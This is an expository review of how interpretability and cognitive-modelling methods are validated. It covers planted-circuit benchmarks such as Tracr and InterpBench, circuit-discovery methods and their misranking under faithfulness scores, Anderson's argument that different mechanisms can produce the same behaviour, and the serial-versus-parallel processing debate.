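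The hybrid contains the handwritten model as a special case, so the near-tie is expected if the handwritten rules were already close to the best this structure allows. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people use richer memories of past trials than the structure can represent. The recovery test supports this conclusion by making it unlikely that the recurrent network outperformed the other models merely because it was more flexible.

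Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, studied 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines and had either one or six free choices per game. People's first free choices are more variable when they have six, and the study tested whether the extra variability is random or follows a hidden rule. Neural networks fitted the data better than the standard model. But even when the networks were given each participant's identity, their accuracy was 6.0 percentage points lower in the longer games, almost the same as the 6.1-point drop for standard models fitted to each person. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the variability is truly random. That inference depends on the networks' ability to detect a hidden rule, which researchers could measure by simulating participants who follow one.

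Recovery tests are also becoming the standard way to evaluate systems that write cognitive models automatically. *auto-psych* (2026) removed a known model from its system's starting set, generated data from that model and let the system search for an explanation. The best model the system found consistently matched the true one better than any model in the starting set did. The system did even better at recovering invented "alien" models, possibly because they were simpler.

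*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) tested a similar system on three theories, including GCM and SUSTAIN, two well-known theories of how people learn categories. Without noise, the system recovered all three perfectly. With noise, success depended on the theory. The system still recovered GCM every time and SUSTAIN at all but the highest noise level. The paper suggests that the system may be biased toward writing models that resemble GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, a win for GCM on real data could have the same weakness as a win for M1 in the bandit study, because GCM would sometimes win on data that another theory had generated.

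## Recovering known circuits

The equivalent of model recovery for circuits is checking whether a method finds the components and connections that a network uses. Researchers take a network whose circuit they already know, run the method on it, and count the true connections it finds and the false ones it adds. In an ordinary trained network, they can measure only faithfulness, the match between the circuit's output and the whole network's output.

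### Networks with a planted circuit

One way to know a network's circuit is to write it as a program and compile the program into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks out certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

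One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
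3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running vector at each position that all layers read from and add to.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The result has a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Researchers therefore know exactly where each variable is and which block computes it.

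Transformers that Tracr compiles from RASP programs are easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to recover the RASP program from the compiled weights. It reproduced the exact program in more than 30% of test cases and a functionally equivalent one in more than 70%. In roughly 40% of cases, the recovered program differed from the original but was functionally equivalent to it.

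Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, there is no superposition because every variable has its own dimensions, and the compiler leaves out layer normalisation, a standard part of language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the architecture contains only the components the program needs. This makes the test too easy in one respect, since a circuit-finding method has few irrelevant components to rule out. Lindner and colleagues also trained a linear projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, which creates superposition but leaves the empty components empty.

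The other way is to train a network to use a chosen circuit. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a stricter version of interchange intervention training. Researchers assign each variable of a simple algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they swap values in both, as in a test of causal abstraction, and penalise the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

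The original technique doesn't test the unassigned components. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and one component computes it correctly, but two others add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the network always gives the right answer and passes every swap of the assigned component. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the unassigned components as well and penalise any change in the answer. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result 100% of the time on the validation data.

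InterpBench has 86 of these networks. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of a circuit for **indirect object identification (IOI)**, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The networks have attention heads that aren't part of the circuit, and in the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much as in an ordinarily trained network. When they removed the components that one circuit-finding method rejected, the change in accuracy was closer to that in ordinary networks than the change in Tracr networks was.

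The circuit is less certain in InterpBench. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for the same constant changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with zero instead, some outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable. The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails here will not work on a large language model, but this argument holds only if planting a circuit doesn't create extra difficulties.

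### How circuit-finding methods work

GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model used in most circuit research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each component can pass information to every later one, which gives about 32,000 connections, or edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges. Researchers test an edge by running the network on a clean prompt and replacing the signal along that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names changed.

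**ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery) does this one edge at a time. If the replacement changes the output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next edge in the network that remains. This is slow. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applied ACDC to ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, and each search took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs of the network.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effects of all edges at once. Let m be the network's preference for the correct answer, a the signal along an edge on the clean prompt and a′ the signal on the corrupted prompt. The estimated drop in m from replacing the signal is

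effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

where the derivative, taken at the clean prompt, is the slope of m with respect to the signal that the receiving component gets. One backward pass through the network supplies all the slopes. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest estimates.

The slope at one point can badly misestimate an edge's effect. Suppose m rises with the signal a but levels off at 1, so m = min(1, a), and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one lowers m from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives this essential edge a score of zero. **EAP-IG**, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean values. The slope is 1 at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the difference of 2 gives the correct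 effect of 1. One variant of EAP-IG interpolates the activations layer by layer, and another interpolates only the network's input, which takes less compute.

Even a perfect measurement of each edge can fail if either of two edges can substitute for the other. Suppose m = max(a, b), and both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing either signal alone with its corrupted value changes nothing, so both edges get a score of zero. ACDC does slightly better because it removes whichever edge it tests first and must then keep the other. Its circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism. Errors below the threshold τ can also accumulate. Removing 100 edges that each change the output by slightly less than τ can change it by almost 100τ.

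Khadka's comparison shows that EAP-IG's shortcut can lead to a much larger circuit. To reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on a task about documenting Python functions, ACDC kept 502 edges and EAP-IG needed about 2,000. On a task about gendered pronouns, which relies on fewer edges, EAP-IG did well with only 100.

### Scores on planted circuits

The usual score for a method on a known circuit is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

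Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 InterpBench networks, which contain planted circuits. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. A method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep did almost as well, but its node-level version, subnetwork probing, did clearly worse than ACDC. The planted circuits thus showed a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, at least for small networks, that an earlier comparison had not found using a weaker standard, mostly circuits that people had identified by hand.

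Plain EAP performed poorly, perhaps partly because of how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy on the swaps. EAP relies on a single gradient, so it may do better on networks not trained this way.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known comparison of methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in *MIB*. One of its two tracks, circuit localisation, mostly uses four pretrained language models whose circuits nobody knows, and scores methods by faithfulness at various circuit sizes. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Only one column in this track has a known correct circuit, because its results come from a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a planted IOI circuit.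 The table compares that column with the results for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

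Exact patching has the best faithfulness in GPT-2 small but the worst recovery of the planted circuit, below that of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are replaced together. Neither explanation seems sufficient for a recovery score as low as 0.28, since reversing the ranking would have scored 0.72. Something systematic must have pushed the true edges down the list. EAP with average activations has good recovery and poor faithfulness. The two columns give no reason to treat faithfulness and recovery as substitutes for each other, though they come from different networks and so don't prove that the two conflict.

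The benchmark's causal variable localisation track has no known correct answer. Researchers propose an algorithm, such as carrying the one in two-digit addition, and use each method to look for its variables in the network. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. For the carry variable in Llama 3.1, the best method reached 65% in its best layer. This score doesn't show whether the method missed the variable or the network doesn't add numbers that way.

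Newer results have mostly improved the scores that don't require a known circuit. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains from combining several methods and from filtering out edges whose effects change sign between samples. None of the new entries has a score for the planted circuit.

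A circuit can also score well on faithfulness without describing the network accurately. The benchmark's second faithfulness measure, the circuit performance ratio, averages faithfulness over circuit sizes and has no upper limit. The best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 2.43, which means that its circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full network does. A high score is useful for finding components that help with the task, but circuits that score this far above the network must be leaving out something it does.

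Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to planted circuits in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses a sparse linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, and keeps the connections with nonzero weights. It makes no interventions. On 16 InterpBench networks and the IOI network, it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG while using a fraction of the compute. Attribution methods gained strikingly little from interventions here, given that interventions are supposed to be the main advantage of interpretability over purely observational research. The result may not carry over to networks in which many components are correlated for unrelated reasons.

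### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

A method can return the wrong circuit because its search missed the true one, which scores higher, or because its score doesn't favor the true circuit. More computing time or a better algorithm should help in the first case, but in the second, a better search will only lead further from the true circuit. Hübner and Pelzer's random starting points were an example of failed search, while the autoencoders with too few active entries had a faulty objective. With a planted circuit, researchers can tell the two problems apart by scoring the true circuit. The search is at fault if the true circuit scores higher than the one the method returned, and the score is at fault otherwise.

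Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined the score separately from the search, much as simulations can test BIC separately from the fitting of models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network. Ten tasks came from InterpBench. The other four use pretrained language models and circuits that people had found earlier:

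- IOI;
- Greater-Than, which requires a later year to complete a phrase such as "from 1812 to 18";
- Docstring, which requires the next argument in the documentation of a Python function;
- Acronym, which requires the letters of an acronym.

The main score was

F(S) = −average KL(network's output ‖ circuit's output)

where S is the circuit and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Geng and colleagues calculated F on 100 prompts with three kinds of replacement for the signals outside the circuit: signals from other prompts (resampling), average signals, and zeros.

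They then measured how well each circuit reproduced the network's behaviour on 100 new prompts. This measure, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact network, except for Greater-Than, where it is the share of answers with a valid later year. Q is always measured under resampling. A pair of circuits, B and W, is **misranked** if B has a higher Q but W has a higher F.

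In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues removed some edges from the known or published circuit and added the same number from outside it, without using a discovery method. The edits ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit. The table shows how often F misranked two edited circuits in the pretrained models.

| Task | Resampling | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
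| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit with the higher score under zero replacement was slightly worse than choosing at random. When this choice was wrong, the chosen circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. On the InterpBench tasks, misranking rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% under resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% under zero replacement.

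The second experiment used circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP (the method that learns which edges to keep). Geng and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits from the same method and task. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

| Method | Pretrained models, resampling | Pretrained models, zeros | InterpBench, resampling | InterpBench, zeros |
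|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) | 29.5% (6.0) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) | 5.7% (0.3) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) | 51.9% (1.5) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) | 38.9% (0.3) |

F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs from pretrained models under resampling. Other faithfulness scores had similar error rates, so the choice of KL divergence doesn't explain the problem. But most of these errors are small. In three of the four tasks, Q is based on 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so an average loss of 0.9 to 2 percentage points is about three to six answers. A different set of test prompts could reverse many of these pairs. The error rates therefore probably overstate how often faithfulness favours a circuit that is really worse, although ties lower the rates because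 they count as pairs but never as errors.

The evidence is much stronger for zero replacement than for resampling. Among the edited circuits from pretrained models, 65% of the pairs misranked under zero replacement differed in Q by at least five points, compared with 12% of those misranked under resampling. Researchers who use resampling therefore have much less reason to worry.

### Context distortion

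Geng and colleagues explain the misranking with **context distortion**. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit to isolate it, the components inside still receive some of the replacement signals, which changes how the circuit behaves. A circuit can then score high because it performs well with the artificial signals, even if it is a poor copy of what the network normally does.

Suppose an accurate circuit multiplies its result by a value from outside the circuit, and this value is 1 on every prompt. Resampling replaces 1 with 1, so the circuit still works. Zero replacement multiplies the result by 0, so the circuit fails completely, while a cruder circuit that doesn't use the outside value keeps working and scores higher. InterpBench networks are likely to have this problem because their training allows components outside the circuit to supply constants. Some of their high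 error rates under zero replacement may therefore come from how Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits.

To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs, half from each group of tasks, that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the signals that the intact network would have sent from outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. They grouped the signals by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both the first set of prompts and the held-out set.

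Geng and colleagues repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the artificial context. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each pair had up to 50 chances of repair, and restoring 80% of the groups returns much of the network to normal. The figure would mean more alongside results from the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoration reversed those rankings just as easily, this would show that rankings are fragile in general, not that the original signals reveal the better circuit. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed on its own, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

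Context distortion also explains the errors under resampling less completely. F and Q use the same kind of replacement in that case, so both measure the circuit in an artificial context. They differ only in their prompts and in what they compare, which is whole probability distributions for F and final answers for Q. Whether a change in probabilities flips the final answer depends on how close the answer was as well as on the size of the change. Restoring signals corrected 49 of the 50 selected errors under resampling, so context does affect F in these cases, but the disagreement with Q must originate in the prompts or in what F and Q compare.

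The study's most important limit is that its standard, Q, measures behaviour, and a circuit can reproduce the network's answers without using the network's mechanism. This problem appeared on the InterpBench tasks, where the planted circuit is the known mechanism. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the planted circuit of the same size, and on the tenth they tied at 100%. On one task, the planted circuit agreed with the network on 97.3% of answers and the EAP-IG circuits on 99.8%.

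Geng and colleagues are clear that their result shows a failure to rank circuits by behaviour and does not identify the mechanism. A correct circuit should reproduce the network's behaviour, so a score that penalises this is flawed. But a score that agreed perfectly with Q could still favour the wrong mechanism, because even a very small network can contain many circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. The edited circuits would allow a more direct test. Researchers know how many planted edges each one has lost, so they could check how often faithfulness favours the circuit that has lost more.

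### Circuits found by people

Most studies of pretrained models judge their results against circuits that earlier researchers found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, treats circuit discovery as classification, counting components in the published circuit as correct and all others as errors. This assumes that the published circuits are complete and correct, but nobody knows whether they are.

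Some published circuits do not reliably reproduce their network's answers. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the ten planted circuits agreed with their networks on 97% to 100% of answers. The published IOI circuit reached 99%, but the one for Acronym reached 88% and the one for Docstring only 34%. A method that recovered the Docstring circuit exactly would therefore return a circuit that disagrees with the network about two thirds of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from translating a published diagram into a list of edges. For one InterpBench circuit, a literal translation had 30 edges, while the version that preserved the original computation needed 587.

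Khadka's *MechRL* shows what researchers can and cannot learn from published circuits. Khadka trained a program by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping faithfulness high. To make sure that it had found real mechanisms and had not merely learned to exploit the score, Khadka ran three checks on behaviours it had not seen in training:

- **Recovery**: the circuit should contain the components that people had identified.
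- **Necessity**: removing the circuit from the network should destroy the behaviour.
- **Specificity**: a random circuit of the same size should not be faithful.

The circuits passed all three tests. They contained all 7 published components for gendered pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. Removing the circuit reduced faithfulness to about zero, and the random circuits also had zero faithfulness. Khadka concludes that the program captured the actual mechanisms, because people had found the published components without using the program's reward.

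This conclusion goes too far. The recovery check counts missing components but not superfluous ones, so a circuit that included the whole network would pass. The circuit for gendered pronouns had 628 edges, but ACDC found one with 67 edges that was still 94% faithful. The necessity check has the same weakness, since removing too much also destroys the behaviour. Random circuits are an easy comparison because they rarely contain an unbroken path from input to output. Khadka's comparison with the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG is harder and more informative. The program matched or beat those edges on nine of ten behaviours, but this comparison also uses faithfulness.

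The published circuits are also a less independent check on automated methods than they seem. As Khadka describes, the people who found them chose a behaviour, replaced parts of the network and checked whether the behaviour persisted. Automated methods do much the same thing faster. If replacing signals one at a time hides a backup component, both the researchers and the software may miss it, and their matching results would look like a successful recovery. Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can likewise produce the same mistake.

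Disagreement with a published circuit is just as hard to interpret. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all restored the behaviour perfectly in a patching test, and each found 60% to 67% of the published heads. When everything outside each method's circuit was set to zero, EAP scored 0.88 for faithfulness and EAP-GP only 0.22, although EAP-GP overlapped slightly more with the published circuit. Another method, CD-T, selected 15 components, 12 of them MLP layers, and found none of the published heads. This would be a failure if the circuit had been planted, but here it could also mean that the published circuit, which consists of attention heads, leaves out MLP layers that matter.

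Published circuits are still useful because, unlike planted circuits, they come from real language models. If a method misses an attention head whose role is supported by several independent experiments, that is good evidence against the method. If it finds extra components, that is much weaker evidence, because they may be parts of the mechanism that people overlooked.

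## Different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

A circuit can match every answer a network gives without being the mechanism the network uses. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about how the mind represents imagined objects. One side thought the mind uses something like a picture, with its own spatial layout. The other thought it uses propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, and stores verbal information in the same format.

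Those who thought mental images were like pictures relied on experiments such as mental rotation. When people decide whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the larger the angle between the drawings, as if they were rotating a mental picture through the angles in between. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that no behavioural data, including these results, could settle the dispute.

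### Anderson's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Experiments never test a representation alone. A format for storing information predicts nothing until the theory adds processes that use it.
2. Any such theory consists of three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. A response rule, D, turns an internal state into a response.
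3. Take a second theory with a different kind of representation and its own encoding, E*. Suppose a one-to-one map f translates every state of the first theory into a state of the second, and the reverse translation, f⁻¹, is computable. Suppose also that the two encodings correspond, so that E*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus S.
4. The second theory can then use the processes T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ and D* = D∘f⁻¹. Read from right to left, T* translates a state back into the first format, applies T and translates the result into the second format.
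5. Each step of the second theory can take as long as the matching step of the first.

To see that the responses agree, suppose T changes state x into state y. The second theory represents x as f(x), so

T*(f(x)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(x)))) = f(T(x)) = f(y)

D*(f(y)) = D(f⁻¹(f(y))) = D(y)

After every step, the second theory's state is still the translation of the first's, and in the end both give the same response. If step 5 holds, they also predict the same reaction times.

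Model recovery cannot distinguish the two theories, because they would fit every simulated data set equally well. More data would reduce the near-mimicry that researchers measure with cross-fitting, but these two theories would remain indistinguishable.

The argument covers only pairs of theories for which the map in step 3 preserves every distinction the first theory makes. Suppose a description contains "the lamp is left of the chair" but no distance. Two pictures with different distances then share one description, so f is not one-to-one. If people take longer to shift attention across larger distances in a picture, this description cannot reproduce their reaction times. Adding the distance to the description solves this problem, and Anderson assumes that propositions can express everything a picture contains.

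### The rotated letter

Anderson illustrates the argument with a 1973 experiment by Cooper and Shepard. Participants see a tilted letter, such as an R, and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image.

In the picture theory, E copies the letter into a grid of ones and zeros. T repeatedly rotates the grid by a small angle until the letter is upright. D then compares the grid with a stored upright R and answers "normal" if the two are similar enough.

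The propositional theory describes the R as six line segments. Its propositions give the segments' shapes, lengths and endpoints, the angles between them, and the letter's orientation. E* is a program that produces this description from the grid. Because E only copies the stimulus, the map f is the same program as E*.

The T* from the proof would draw a grid from the description, rotate the grid and describe the result. Only the orientation changes in the description, so a much simpler T* can add the same small angle to the propositions that specify the orientation. D* compares the final description with a stored description of an upright R.

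Suppose each step turns the letter by 10° and takes 20 milliseconds. Under both theories, rotating a letter tilted by 120° takes 12 steps and 240 milliseconds, and rotating one tilted by 60° takes 6 steps and 120 milliseconds. Both therefore predict that reaction time rises in a straight line with the angle.

Two supporters of imagery, Kosslyn and Pomerantz, had objected that a propositional theory gives no reason to expect gradual rotation. A propositional system could turn a letter by 180° at once by swapping left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that a picture theory gives no reason to expect it either, since a computer can rotate a grid by 180° as easily as by a small angle. Both theories have to add gradual rotation as an extra assumption. This reply is convincing for grids in a computer, but less so for a physical medium in which a pattern has to pass through the positions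 in between.

The simple T* is a plausible mimic of the picture theory, but not an exact one. When a program rotates a grid by 10°, most filled squares land between other squares and the program has to round their positions, so the letter becomes a little more ragged at each step. Adding 10° to a number has no such effect. The two theories could therefore make different errors on very similar shapes. Anderson acknowledges that such shapes would require more care in matching the two response rules. The clumsy T* reproduces even the rounding errors, but it is implausible.

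### Objections and other kinds of evidence

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he denied that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. He also denied that propositional models are as credible as image models just because they can account for the same data. In his view, different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance, as analog images and propositions seem to do.

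The objection to the invertible function is serious if mental images are continuous, because a finite description cannot distinguish infinitely many positions. But Anderson's paper contains a partial answer, which is that a system that cannot respond to very small differences can use only a finite amount of information from a continuous image. A sufficiently detailed description could therefore contain everything that affects behaviour.

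Zenon Pylyshyn was a leading critic of mental pictures, but he also rejected Anderson's conclusion. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two theories weakly equivalent if their mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce the outputs in the same way. He imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One calculates the times with an equation, and in the other the times follow from the number of operations. He argues that psychologists would prefer the second theory because it explains the times.

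That example doesn't quite fit Anderson's case, in which the two theories go through matching steps and the number of steps explains the times in both. But it does challenge the assumption about timing, because the clumsy T* has to translate, rotate and translate again in the time T needs for the rotation alone. If psychologists knew the mind's basic operations and how long each one takes, they might be able to rule this out. Anderson concedes this but notes that nobody had that knowledge.

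Pylyshyn also argues that a claim about a mechanism can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it. This is right, and it doesn't contradict Anderson's argument, which concerns what behavioural data can show and doesn't settle which mechanism is in the brain.

Anderson responded to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper had already answered several likely objections. One was that T* looks contrived. Anderson answered that the proof shows only that some mimic exists, and that the simplest mimic may be much simpler than the one in the proof. Another was that the picture theory predicted the results, while the propositional theory had to be adjusted afterwards. He replied that researchers often had only an intuition that a picture would behave this way, and that any strict prediction depended on assumptions about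 processes.

He then considers whether other kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- **Physiology.** Anyone who could watch the brain work on a picture would have an answer, but the evidence at the time was indirect. For example, the right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Supporters of imagery took this as a sign of two formats. But the right half could also store propositions about visual information, or it could contain the procedures for spatial tasks.
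- **Parsimony.** A single format needs only one set of laws. If visual and verbal information turned out to follow different laws in many experiments, the theory of a single format would need so many special assumptions that it would stop being credible.
- **Efficiency.** The programming language INTERLISP has lists, arrays and strings. Lists could do the work of the other two, but much more slowly. Anderson finds it plausible that the mind has three formats for the same reason, although parsimony favours one.

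Some experiments bear on both parsimony and efficiency. Cooper and others found that people matched complex shapes as quickly as simple ones, while complexity seemed to slow them down with verbal material. A theory that uses one format for both would have to assume that the mind can match everything quickly but doesn't use that ability for verbal material. Anderson calls this outrageously inefficient, but he doubts the experiments because the more complex shapes also differed from the wrong alternatives at more points, so participants could succeed while remembering a smaller share of each shape.

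Anderson concludes that parsimony and efficiency might reveal how many formats the mind has, but not whether one of them is pictorial. He thinks psychologists would need decisive physiological data to settle that. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller argues that one cannot explain human abilities with computational models while denying that the models' states correlate with types of brain state.

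According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most observers eventually decided that Anderson's equivalence was not very important, because it was a special case of a familiar point in the philosophy of science: any theory can fit any evidence if its supporters may add whatever assumptions they like. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the dispute cannot be settled. But Anderson's argument still shows that it is a mistake, and a common one, to treat a good fit as evidence for a representation when the fit depends mostly on assumptions about processes. This mistake is just as easy to make with neural networks, where a later layer can undo an invertible change to an earlier one.

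### Serial and parallel processing

Psychologists have made more progress with serial and parallel processes, another pair of mechanisms that can produce the same behaviour. A serial process works on one item at a time, while a parallel process works on all of them at once, though it may finish them at different times. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise short lists and then decide whether a test item had been on the list. Average reaction time rose linearly with list length, and Sternberg concluded that people check the items one by one.

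Suppose a serial process finishes items at random moments, at a rate of 10 per second. Each item takes 100 milliseconds on average, so four take 400. Now suppose a parallel process has the same total rate but shares it equally among all unfinished items. With four items, each has a rate of 2.5 per second, and the first finishes after 100 milliseconds on average. The remaining three then have a rate of 3.33 per second each, so the next finishes after another 100 milliseconds on average. This continues until all four are finished, again after an average of 400 milliseconds.

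The table compares these two processes with a parallel process in which each item has a rate of 10 per second, however many items there are. The times are the average number of milliseconds taken to finish the whole list.

| Items | Serial | Parallel, shared rate | Parallel, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 183 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 208 |

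The serial process and the shared-rate process produce the same average reaction times and the same spread, because each total is a sum of independent waiting times with the same distribution in both processes. We therefore could not distinguish them even with a million trials of Sternberg's task.

*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains where Sternberg's inference went wrong. Sternberg had compared his data with parallel processes of unlimited capacity, like the one in the last column. These all produce a curve that becomes flatter as the list grows, so the straight line ruled them out, but it left parallel processes with limited capacity possible. A straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line can be much stronger evidence for parallel processing, because a serial process would have to work faster on longer lists to produce it.

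Psychologists knew about this problem by the early 1970s. Townsend complains that many of them still went back to treating straight lines as proof of serial processing, often because they thought it the simpler explanation. He doubts that it is simpler, because a rising line can become almost flat with practice. On a parallel account, the same process has gained capacity, whereas on a serial account one kind of process has turned into another.

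*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) lists three other properties that researchers have often confused with whether processing is serial or parallel: the stopping rule (whether people must process every item before responding), dependency (whether items affect one another) and capacity. An experiment that changes only the number of items cannot separate all of these.

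### Slowing two subprocesses separately

Townsend's answer to mimicry is to run better experiments. One of them uses two factors, each of which slows a different subprocess. For example, a participant might have to check two items on a screen, and the experimenter can make either one harder to see. The experimenter measures the average reaction time (RT) for all four combinations and calculates

interaction = (RT with both slow − RT with only A slow) − (RT with only B slow − RT with both fast)

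where A and B are the two subprocesses. The first bracket is the cost of slowing B when A is already slow, and the second is the cost of slowing B when A is fast.

Suppose each subprocess takes 100 milliseconds on average when fast and 300 when slow, with the same kind of random finishing times as before. A and B run independently, and neither takes capacity from the other. The average times in milliseconds are then as follows.

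| Process | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Parallel, both must finish | 150 | 325 | 450 | −50 |
| Parallel, first to finish is enough | 50 | 75 | 150 | +50 |

In the serial process, slowing B always adds 200 milliseconds, so the effects of slowing A and B are additive. When both parallel subprocesses must finish, the effects are subadditive. Slowing B adds 175 milliseconds if A is fast but only 125 if A is slow, because the participant often has to wait for A anyway. When only one has to finish, the effects are superadditive. Slowing B adds 25 milliseconds if A is fast and 75 if A is slow, because a fast A usually finishes before a slow B. The signs of these interactions don't depend on the distribution of finishing times in this example, and Townsend cites proofs for independent parallel processes in general.

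The method descends from one that Sternberg introduced in 1969. Sternberg assumed that the subprocesses were serial and used the interaction between two factors to find out whether they affected the same subprocess. Townsend and others worked out the interactions that other arrangements would produce, so the interaction can now also be evidence against the serial assumption.

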